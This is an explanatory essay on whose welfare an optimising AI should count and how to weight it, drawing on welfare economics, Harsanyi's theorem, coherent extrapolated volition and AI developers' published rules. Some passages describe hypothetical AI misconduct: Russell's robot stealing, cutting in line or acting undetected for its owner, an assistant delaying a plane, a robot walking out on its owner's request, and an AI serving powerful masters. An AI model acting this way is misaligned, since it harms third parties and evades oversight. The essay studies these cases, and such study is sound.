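# Whose welfare should an AI maximise? Specifying the beneficiaries of optimisation

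## What must be decided before a machine can maximise welfare?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by optimisation, which means they search for the action that scores highest on a measure their designers have chosen. Designers who want that measure to represent welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, have to specify whose lives it covers, what counts as a life going well, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Welfare economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers studied these choices long before computers could act on them. Some people worry that a machine told to do as much good as possible would favour the groups of people it rates as most productive, and whether it would do so depends on these choices.

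Suppose a health ministry gives an AI control of its annual budget and tells it to "maximise welfare". The system can forecast what every clinic, drug and screening programme would achieve. It still cannot rank a budget that favours hip replacements for retired people against one that favours care for newborns, because the ranking depends on more than forecasts. Someone must also decide whether foreign residents and children not yet born count, whether a patient who reports contentment after years of severe pain is doing well, and whether transforming one life with a costly drug is a larger gain than spending the same money to ease a thousand lives slightly.

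Systems already in use avoid these questions by pursuing a much narrower objective. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, describe a tool that has helped Sierra Leone's government distribute scarce medicines among public health facilities since 2023. Every quarter the tool forecasts demand at each facility and computes the division of stock that minimises expected unmet demand, the number of eligible patients whom facilities turn away. Only pregnant women and children under five are eligible under the country's free care scheme, so a forty-year-old man is not counted. For any given medicine, each eligible patient who leaves without it counts equally, however ill she is. Nobody records those patients, so the researchers judged the tool by consumption of medicines, which they estimate it raised by 19% in the five pilot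 districts.

In *Behind the Paper*, a first-person account of the project, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether to put rural clinics first or to keep larger facilities from running out. Field visits helped by showing that small clinics were often closed and that patients in urgent need travelled to the larger ones. But people still had to set the aim, which was to turn away as few patients as possible.

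### The objective function and its terms

An objective function is a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives a simple one for deciding whom to "treat", which may mean giving them a loan, a job or a university place. The system uses a person's recorded features X to predict an outcome Y, and treats the person if the prediction exceeds a cost c. This maximises the expected value of h(X) × (Y − c), where h(X) is 1 if the system treats the person and 0 otherwise. Y might be repayment for a bank or survival for a hospital, so the same algorithm helps different people depending on the outcome chosen. Kasy's larger point is that such a system pursues one objective in a society whose members have many, so nearly everything it does creates winners and losers, and somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses.

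A weighted sum is the simplest way of doing that:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here W is the score of an outcome. The numbers 1 to n label the individuals whom the objective covers. Anyone else has no term, so what happens to them doesn't change W directly. Each u is one individual's welfare in that outcome. Each w is a welfare weight, which multiplies that individual's welfare before it is added to the total. Suppose budget A leaves Ann with a welfare of 7 and Ben with 2, while budget B leaves both with 4. With every weight at 1, A scores 9 and B scores 8. Doubling Ben's weight puts B ahead, 12 to 11. Removing Ben from the list puts A ahead again, 7 to 4.

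Changing the scale used to measure welfare can have the same effect as changing the weights. If a different questionnaire put Ben's welfare at 4 and 8 rather than 2 and 4, equal weights would make B win, 12 to 11, as doubling his weight did. Equal weights therefore mean little until someone has decided how Ann's units compare with Ben's, which economists call an interpersonal comparison. Kasy notes that people's choices, the usual evidence in economics, show what each person prefers but not whether one person is better off than another. Some models in law and economics add up money, so an extra euro counts the same for a billionaire as for someone who is starving. Health bodies use other units. *The reference case*, part of a 2013 methods guide that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has since replaced, counts benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs),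 which are years of life marked down for poor health. It gives each additional QALY the same weight whoever receives it.

Economists use the term welfare function for any rule that turns many people's welfare into one ranking of outcomes, and many of these rules are not weighted sums. Kasy writes the general case as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), with V in place of u. But when a policy changes everyone's welfare only slightly, any smooth F behaves like a weighted sum, and the change in F is the total of each person's change in welfare multiplied by a weight. The weight is the rate at which F rises with that person's welfare, and it may shift as the person becomes better or worse off. People have long disputed where the weights should come from. Kasy also suggests inferring the weights that would justify the policies a society has adopted, to gauge whose interests have power there.

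### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the designer's choices into standing (whom to include), measurement (how to find out what each of them values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Candidates for standing include children, future generations, animals and AIs themselves. Baum was writing about AIs that act on society's combined ethical views, but he adds that an AI built to maximise welfare directly faces similar issues, since it too must include or exclude future generations.

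Baum's running example is self-driving cars. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to anybody else, though the fuel it wastes at high speed harms the rest of the world. If an occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car would learn to hurry from her driving record but to save energy from her answers to a questionnaire. Either method has some claim to capture her "true" view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Much of that spread seems to come from the method of measurement, so the choice of method could decide whether an AI gives any weight to the future.

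Combining the results is no easier. If three voters rank three options in rotating order, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A, which leaves no winner. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in effect gave the most influence to the users who talked to it most, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem in public health, where language models can turn a health worker's plain-language request into an objective function. Changing the objective to suit one request could affect different parts of the population very differently. The paper proposes an "adjudicator", a component outside the language model that handles such trade-offs using a welfare function the user selects.

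Baum's central claim is that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". If the ministry told its system to find out whose welfare should count and then maximise it, the system could hold a poll. But a poll of citizens and a poll of all residents might disagree about whether to treat migrants, so the system needs a rule for whom to poll before it can start. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A narrow starting rule can later expand to cover the people it excludes, but only if those already included agree.

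Instead of polling people, a designer might ask the system to reason its way to the correct moral theory. Some writers have hoped that a superintelligent AI would do this better than people have. But the designer has then decided that nobody's vote counts, and the system still needs premises and a standard for when an argument is good enough to act on. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong. A designer who would switch the system off for reaching that conclusion is relying on some other standard. Learning from human examples also requires such choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that someone must still choose the moral expert or the data from which the system learns, and decide whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths. Facts about what people do and believe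 cannot settle the matter, since people may be mistaken.

The argument shows that some starting rule always applies, whether or not anyone chose it. It does not show that designers must answer every question themselves, since they can write a procedure and leave its result open. The choice of procedure would also hardly matter if every sensible procedure led to the same answer. Baum accepts this for aggregation, which becomes irrelevant once everyone's measured views agree, but he sees no reason to count on agreement in advance.

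Current language models can apply a principle of distribution without being asked to. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, without naming the values at stake. All the models leaned towards the options that the researchers had coded as justice, and within justice they favoured equal division over greater need. They leaned towards justice most when a committee was deciding, and moved towards the patient's good or wishes when a clinician or the patient was deciding. Part of that shift may come from the cases, since committees tend to face questions of rationing.

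### Welfare, preferences and moral views

What is best for a person can differ from what they want, and both can differ from what they think is right. For example, an eighty-year-old man with failing knees might ask for a new drug that would do nothing for him, when physiotherapy would get him walking to the shops again. He might also have long believed that public money should go to the young before it goes to people his age. A system that maximises his welfare would book the physiotherapist, one that satisfies his preferences would prescribe the drug, and one that follows his moral views would spend the money on a children's ward.

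A different theory of welfare narrows this gap. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists three accounts of welfare: the satisfaction of preferences, the balance of pleasure over pain, and a set of objective goods such as health, knowledge and relationships. On the first account, welfare and preferences coincide by definition. Gabriel considers a refinement that counts only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. The man would presumably ask for the physiotherapy if he were well informed, but a person can know all the facts and still want something harmful. The man's moral view remains separate in any case, because it concerns what other people are owed.

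According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preferences dominate both the theory and the practice of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, observes that people who have lived with little often come to want little, so a system that allocates scarce goods by preference may give them the least. Some people also want others to do badly, and a system that counted such wishes automatically would leave the disliked group worse off. An AI that followed people's moral views could also disregard welfare. If most of a population believed that workers deserve better care than the unemployed, an AI faithful to that belief would favour workers without calculating anybody's welfare.

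### What "productive" can mean

Talk of productive people runs together three different claims, and each enters the weighted sum at a different place.

Productivity, in its ordinary sense, is what a person produces that benefits others. Suppose a fixed sum can treat either 100 retired people with arthritis, who gain 4 units of welfare each, or 100 injured nurses, who gain 3 each. If only the patients' welfare is counted, treating the retired people produces more, 400 units against 300. If each nurse's return to work also raises other people's welfare by 2 units in total, treating the nurses produces 500 units, which is more than 400. Everyone's welfare still has a weight of 1; the total changes because the nurses' recovery benefits others. Bioethicists call this instrumental value, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists promoting it among the principles for allocating scarce medical resources.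 Health systems differ on whether to count it. NICE has instructed its evaluators to exclude productivity costs, whereas the Netherlands includes them as standard, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation. The worry is that counting contribution gives lower priority to people who contribute little or whose contribution nobody records. A parent who cares for a disabled child at home, for example, may contribute a great deal and earn nothing. In Kasy's hiring example, productivity means only contribution to the firm's profits.

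A person can also be productive in the sense of getting a lot of welfare from a given amount of resources. This is called conversion efficiency, and it need not have anything to do with work. An idle heir who responds well to a drug converts it efficiently, while a hard-working nurse with three other illnesses may not. The difference here lies in the recipient's own u, and the people at risk are those who need the most resources for the same gain in welfare.

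Lastly, some people use "productive" as a mark of rank, implying that the welfare of such people is worth more. A system that gave their welfare greater weight would prefer the high-ranking patient even when both patients would gain equally and nobody else would be affected. Setting every weight to 1 excludes this by definition, without affecting contribution or conversion efficiency.

Published research on AI can blur these senses too. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models distributed tasks among 12 smaller models, and scored efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost. Most of the allocators gave a large share of the tasks to a few recipients, which the paper calls utilitarian, after the moral theory that aims at the greatest total welfare. But in the simulation, a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it receives. Each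 task adds the same amount of welfare whoever gets it, so giving more tasks to a few recipients could raise output but not total welfare.

The worry about a welfare maximiser is about an AI that distributes a limited resource, using beliefs about groups, to serve an objective that rises with people's welfare. It can seldom observe how much each person will gain or contribute, so it predicts. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) names age, income and health status among the attributes on which allocation policies in public health rely. The highest-scoring allocation might then give members of some groups less than others in equal need, and in the extreme let them die, because the system expects helping them to achieve less or because its objective gives their gains a lower weight. Better data would help if the expectations are false, as they would be if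 the system treated wages as a measure of contribution, but would make the disadvantage more consistent if they are true. Whether the highest-scoring allocation does disadvantage these groups depends on the weights, how much each person stands to gain, and how far the benefits spread to others.

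## Who should be counted?

Leaving someone out of a weighted sum has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. A welfare maximiser would help them only if that benefited the people it does count. A ministry's AI that counted only citizens might treat a foreign nurse's arthritis to get her back to work, but it would have no such reason to treat her retired mother.

An AI's designers could count only the welfare of its owner, a country's citizens or all living humans, or they could also include future people, animals and AI systems.

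### The owner or user

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply, and the developer does not change course after learning of this. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Better engineering would not help, because the system already does what the developer wants, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets to protect everyone else.

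The best argument for counting only an AI's owner is that a similar arrangement already works for people. A lawyer serves her client, and the law protects the other side. Owners also know what they want and can correct a machine that gets it wrong, and the designer does not have to weigh one person against another.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In passages quoted in a critical review, Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, he imagines a robot called Robbie whose owner, Harriet, cares nothing for other people. Robbie might steal from bank accounts on her behalf. If Harriet were liable for all damage, Robbie would just act where nobody could detect it. Even a robot that obeyed the law would find countless ways to benefit her that disadvantage others, such as cutting in line at the checkout, and these would become intolerable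 on a large scale. In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell describes a man who has forgotten his wedding anniversary and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening. The man's digital assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

The review replies that Russell seems to picture a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If most people had one, the robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and loyal machines would cause no more cheating than human servants do. But this assumes that the people at risk have machines about as capable as Harriet's. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard worries less about an AI that fails to learn human values than about one that learns the values of its wealthy and powerful masters and dominates everyone else for their benefit.

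A machine that serves everybody may neglect its owner. Russell wants machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, including those of people other than the user. In his talk, he describes a man who comes home hungry after missing lunch and asks his robot to make dinner. The robot replies that people in South Sudan need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell writes in his book that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build it and humanity would gain nothing. He suggests that the robot should have some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what she paid, or that society should compensate her when it wants the robot to help others.

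The review objects that any extra weight on Harriet could again lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose cooking dinner gives Harriet 2 units of welfare, while the same effort would give a hungry stranger 50. If the stranger's weight is 1, Robbie stays to cook only if Harriet's weight is above 25. Any weight that high would also lead Robbie to delay a plane to give Harriet 10 units, even if the passengers lost 200 in total, because her gain would count for more than 250.

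A comment under the review suggests solving this problem by treating losses from the status quo differently from gains. Robbie could favour Harriet when handing out benefits but count any harm to other people in full. The designer would then have to define the status quo, and the rule would give little protection to people who start with little.

### Whom a system obeys and whose interests it weighs

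An AI can take instructions from one person while weighing the interests of many. A taxi passenger, for example, chooses the route, but the driver must still consider the safety of pedestrians. Conversely, a system that obeyed nobody could still have an objective that benefited only its maker.

AI developers make a similar distinction in their public documents. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, deals largely with whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of a business that builds on the model, then the user's. Other people give no instructions, but the models are supposed to avoid causing them serious harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for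 its Claude models names Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users as "principals", whose instructions carry weight. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

These documents limit how a model may treat outsiders, but they do not specify how much weight anyone's welfare should receive. A mission to benefit all of humanity also does not specify how the benefits should be divided, since everyone could gain a little while a few people gained enormously.

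### A country's citizens

A government that runs an AI has a reason to put its own citizens first. They pay for the system, live under its decisions and can vote out the officials responsible for it. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of the present members of the political community. Most people would still have a government looking after them if every government put its own citizens first.

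However, many of a system's effects cross borders and fall on people who cannot vote against them. Pollution from self-driving cars is one example. In a study that Baum cites, the cars' energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. The arrangement also fails stateless people, and those whose own government is too poor or too hostile to help them.

The argument from taxes and votes supports favouring residents in providing services more strongly than it supports ignoring harm to outsiders. It may justify reserving hospital beds for residents, but not dumping the hospital's waste across the border. A government could therefore limit whom its AI system helps but have it count harm to anyone.

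Aligning an AI with "society" leaves open who should be counted. Korinek and Balwit would include everyone affected, but only "to the extent that society views this as desirable", which raises the earlier problem of whom to poll. The same problem arises with a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on a question.

### All living humans

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for including everyone alive. It would have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, act on what humanity would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would choose after correcting certain mistakes. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then his decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

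Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. His extrapolated volition therefore does not include the killing. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured together, because nobody forms their values alone.

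The AI would then look for coherence, meaning wishes that many people's extrapolated volitions share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes diverged unpredictably, the AI would leave the options open, and if it found no coherence, it would shut down safely. Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky had doubts about fixing the rules on agreement in advance, because they might make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace.

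Coherent extrapolated volition is a way of choosing an objective, which might not be to maximise welfare. People's extrapolated volitions could select a welfare function, a constitution or no AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It would suit a later system whose builders were extremely confident that they could align it with a complicated target.

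Yudkowsky gives several reasons for extrapolating everyone. Programmers are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If they wrote in their own values, other groups would have a motive to fight for control of the AI. He also asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. They would never agree to serve his values, but they might agree to extrapolate all of humanity, believing that people who knew more would embrace Islam. He concludes that he should follow the same advice.

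He rejects giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". Someone would have to define wisdom, and programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the wisest people need extrapolating before anyone can rely on them, he sees no reason not to extrapolate everyone. The objection about defining wisdom also applies to weighting people by productivity, since someone would have to choose what counts as a contribution.

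Arbital adds that "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. The dead do not need a vote, because the living can choose to include them and the dead will not withdraw their support. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes cannot support or oppose the project, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, leaving out powerless living people seems unjust, and their relatives might object.

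A reader commenting on the page disputes that this boundary stands out, because other people might propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, weight for future generations, or weight according to current influence. Equal votes would also sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. That would give powerful people more influence because they are powerful, which is hard to reconcile with the fairness that motivated the proposal.

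Counting everyone at the start also does not guarantee that everyone will still count later. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refuses to build in a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI before it acted.

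Arbital describes a stronger check. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of the people who had helped build it, weighted by how much they had contributed, and let them accept or reject the plan derived from everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity's volition again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if given unchecked power. A second rejection would stop the project. Contributors would have no say over the plan's details, but they could still block what everybody else wanted, and the largest contributors would have the most power to do so.

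### Future people, animals and AI systems

Extrapolated volition counts people's views, whereas a welfare function counts how well lives go. The difference matters for anyone who can suffer but cannot take part in choosing an objective. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, according to Baum, and they are barred from voting on the grounds that they cannot make reasoned judgments. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating a six-month-old baby's mind by itself might not even lead to a human adult. Neither point is a reason to ignore a baby's pain, because an objective can include a being's welfare without giving that being a vote.

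#### Future people

A designer might count only the living and trust them to protect later generations, since future people have no wishes that anyone can consult now and many living people care about their descendants. Baum objects that people typically value future generations less than the present one. Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so an AI serving only the present generation could use up resources that vastly more people will need.

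Adding future people to the sum creates a different difficulty, because the AI's choices affect how many there will be. Ten people with a welfare of 8 each have a total of 80, while twenty people with 5 each have a total of 100, even though each of them is worse off. The designer must decide whether creating a person with a decent life is itself an improvement.

Counting very large numbers of future people could also make living people matter mainly for what they contribute. If a trillion future people count equally, a project that raises the welfare of each by a thousandth of a unit is worth a billion units. The AI might then favour patients whose work advances the project over others who are just as ill, even though everyone has a weight of 1. A very wide boundary can therefore make people's treatment depend on their usefulness to others, much as a narrow boundary does for the people it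 excludes.

#### Animals

Arbital argues against extrapolating the volitions of animals because people could be wrong about how much animals matter morally. If people are right to care about animals, human extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. A minority with strong feelings might be enough, since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. Extrapolated animals might also want strange or terrible things.

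Arbital acknowledges that some of this reasoning would equally support extrapolating only the programmers. The programmers could be wrong to include everybody else, and if including everybody is right, their own extrapolated volitions would lead to it. Arbital answers that other humans, unlike animals, can support the project, tolerate it or get angry at being left out. But babies cannot do these things either, and Arbital's main reasons for including them, that they will live in the future and that it would be unjust to ignore the powerless, also apply to many animals.

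The remaining danger is giving power to minds that may be unable to weigh moral arguments. This is a serious reason to deny pigs a say in the AI's objective, but it doesn't affect whether their suffering should count. If animal suffering does count, the result of the optimisation may depend heavily on how a chicken's welfare compares with a person's, because there are so many chickens.

#### AI systems

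The simplest reason to leave AI systems out is that nobody knows whether any of them has welfare. They are also easy to copy, so if every copy counted as one individual, a company could outweigh a country's population by renting enough computers to run more copies. A super-beneficiary, which could get far more welfare from resources than a human could, might have the strongest claim to nearly all of them.

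The objection to counting only humans is that an error could cause suffering on an immense scale. Arbital and Yudkowsky both consider futures in which most people vote for rules that let them create and hurt artificial people. The victims would have no vote, and an objective that covered only humans would give their suffering no weight. Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as an open question. A designer who shares that uncertainty could give AI welfare some weight without giving AI systems any power over the objective, but would still have to decide what counts as one AI.

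### People left out unintentionally

Designers can exclude people without meaning to. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a tool to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias. The tool infers race from names, addresses and places of education, and reproduces the bias in the examples it learned from. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted was trying to prevent this outcome.

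Missing data can also exclude people who are meant to be counted. Suppose the health ministry's AI forecasts demand for a malaria drug from clinic records. In one village 200 people need the drug each month, but the clinic has run out so often that only 20 still come. The AI sends 20 doses, the clinic turns nobody away, and the records show that all the demand was met. The other 180 people are on the ministry's list of beneficiaries, but the forecast leaves out their need for the drug.

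Ratings can also hide harm to a minority. Developers often pay people to compare or score a language model's answers, then train the model to produce answers those raters would prefer. If 5 of 100 raters belong to a minority, an answer that all five find degrading can still have 95% approval. If none of the raters belongs to that minority, approval may reach 100%. Hiring more raters from the same places would make the figure more precise without revealing the problem.

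Some people are missing from the count because others killed them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that genocide has left the values of Indigenous peoples underrepresented, so an AI that follows the combined values of everyone now alive may inherit that bias. This rule favours whoever has reduced the number of their opponents, though a designer may choose it because it seems neutral. It could even create an incentive to kill people who disagree.

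### How much an included person counts

Democracies and markets can both include every adult. As Baum notes, democracies generally give each person one vote, whereas markets give wealthier people more influence. If an AI measured what people want by what they would pay, it would help a man who offers €1,000 for a slightly faster journey rather than a woman who can offer only €10 for insulin, even though it counted both of them.

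Equal shares of power do not guarantee equal influence either. Arbital discusses a model in which representatives of different views bargain over what the AI should do. In the original version, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell 100 times as bad as the best possible life is good. A 1% chance of that hell is as bad as the best possible life is good, so the majority might give up everything to avoid it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out using an equal chance of dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining.

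A welfare function involves no bargaining, so nobody can gain influence over it by making threats. But it can weight people's welfare unequally. An objective could include every living human and still multiply an engineer's welfare by 1,000 and an unemployed man's by 1.

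## Does adding up welfare require equal weights?

An objective that favours engineers by 1,000 to 1 still adds up everyone's welfare, and the best-known argument for adding welfare doesn't rule out such weights. That argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. From a few modest-looking premises, he concluded that outcomes must be ranked by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The premises allow any positive weights, so 1,000 to 1 satisfies them as well as 1 to 1.

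### Harsanyi's theorem

When Harsanyi wrote, many economists had abandoned the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with any function of economic and social conditions that suited a person's ethical judgements. Harsanyi's theorem permits a much narrower range of functions.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, such as an operation with a 70% chance of success. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out its three premises for a fixed group of people. The first is that each person's good obeys expected utility theory. This means we can give every outcome a number, called its utility for that person, so that one lottery is better for her than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. The second is that the overall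 ranking of lotteries obeys the same theory. The third is the Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Given these premises, we can write the overall ranking as a weighted sum of people's utilities in which every weight is positive.

An example with two people and four outcomes shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a hospital can cure Ann, Ben, both or neither, and a cure raises the patient's utility from 0 to 1. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben is cured. In another, it decides whether both are cured or neither is. Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of ½ in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries must be equally good overall. Since the overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, the value of curing only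 Ann plus the value of curing only Ben must equal the value of curing both plus the value of curing neither. If we set the value of curing neither at 0, the value of curing both is the sum of the values of curing only Ann and curing only Ben.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) extends this reasoning to any number of people and outcomes. According to the paper, Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply various others. None of these proofs determines how much curing Ann is worth compared with curing Ben. The Pareto principle requires only that both values be above 0.

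People who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the theorem. Tossing a coin between curing Ann and curing Ben is certain to leave one worse off than the other, while tossing it between curing both and curing neither is certain to leave them equal. Someone who prefers the second lottery because it guarantees equality must give up the Pareto principle for lotteries, as Greaves acknowledges. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about the overall ranking. When there is only one cure, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But if curing Ann and curing Ben are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is no better than either.

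According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The theorem derives utilities from the ranking of lotteries, and these utilities may not measure welfare. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Raising her welfare from 0 to 1 then adds as much utility as raising it from 1 to 4, so a sum of utilities would favour the worse off, as prioritarianism does. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to use that scale and the dispute is largely about words. But she accepts the further objection that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of welfare.

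### How units can hide a weight

Suppose three people have utilities of 6, 2 and 2 under policy A, and 3, 4 and 4 under policy B. With equal weights, B wins by 11 to 10. If the first person has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, A wins by 16 to 14. With the others' weights still at 1, A wins whenever the first person's weight is above 4/3.

Changing her scale can change the result just as changing her weight can. Doubling her utilities to 12 and 6 makes A win by 16 to 14, even with equal weights. Her life and her ranking of any two lotteries stay the same. Expected utility theory leaves the zero and the unit of each person's scale open, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so no observation of her choices could show which scale is right.

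*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that the weights in Harsanyi's formula can always be absorbed into the utility functions to give an unweighted sum. An AI's objective could therefore contain no visible weights and still favour one person over another. An auditor would need to check how the designers chose each person's units of utility, as well as the formula.

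The doubled scale might also be accurate, if the first person's conversion efficiency really is twice as high. We need a way of comparing her gains with other people's to tell whether the doubling reflects a real difference or a hidden weight.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, he has to compare how much each friend would enjoy it. People make such comparisons constantly, but many economists and philosophers, including the influential economist Lionel Robbins, have called them meaningless because we can observe only our own minds directly.

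Adding up welfare requires comparing people's gains and losses, but not their levels of welfare. In the example above, subtracting 5 from each of the first person's utilities gives 1, 2 and 2 under A and −2, 4 and 4 under B. B still has the larger sum, by 6 to 5, because her loss from choosing B is still 3. But maximin, which picks the outcome that is best for the worst-off person, switches from B to A, because who counts as worst off depends on where each person's scale starts.

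Harsanyi thinks both kinds of comparison are possible. He supposes that the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility, and that people differ because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew the laws and these characteristics, we could work out how much each friend would enjoy the concert. We know little about the laws, so we will make mistakes, particularly about people with very different backgrounds from ours. In his view, this makes the comparisons uncertain rather than meaningless. He admits that some cases may be impossible to settle, such as whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

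This is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness, but it does little to help the people whom an AI misjudges. If the system learned mainly from one social group how a hospital stay or a lost job affects people, its errors would fall most heavily on everyone else. It could consistently underestimate their gains even while giving each of them a weight of 1.

### What makes the weights equal

Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap welfare levels, so the weights in a sum must be equal. If (6, 2, 2) must be exactly as good as (2, 6, 2), then 6w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ = 2w₁ + 6w₂ + 2w₃, which is true only if w₁ = w₂. The same argument works for any other pair. But anonymity protects people only if their welfare is measured on a common scale. If it were applied to the version with doubled utilities, the first person would keep their advantage.

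Peitler and Schlag put everyone's utility on a common scale by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. They show that anonymity, the Pareto principle, expected utility theory and some conditions on which information may matter together lead to an equally weighted sum of these rescaled utilities. The weights are equal because of anonymity. If one outcome is best for Ann and worst for everybody else, and another is best for Ben and worst for everybody else, swapping Ann and Ben turns one into the other, so anonymity requires the two outcomes to be equally good. The weighted sum equals Ann's weight in the first outcome and Ben's weight in the second, so their weights must be the same.

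Using this scale can reverse the decision reached by adding up money. In one of their examples, a monopolist sells to students and to other adults, and a regulator decides whether it may charge them different prices. With separate prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35; under a ban, everyone pays $30. The ban reduces the students' benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars rises. On the 0–1 scale, however, each student falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while each adult rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, the students' loss is larger than the adults' gain, so the ban reduces the total on this scale.

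The result also depends on which outcomes define 0 and 1. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from another economist, Pearce, about a kindergarten with five children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the scale, the extra toy is worth a full unit to each of the four, so letting the child die has the higher total, 4 to 1. If the scale also includes imaginable outcomes in which each of the others dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and the cure has the higher total. Peitler and Schlag derive a version of their rule for each way of setting the scale. A designer using either version has to decide which outcomes to include, and that decision can matter as much as any weight.

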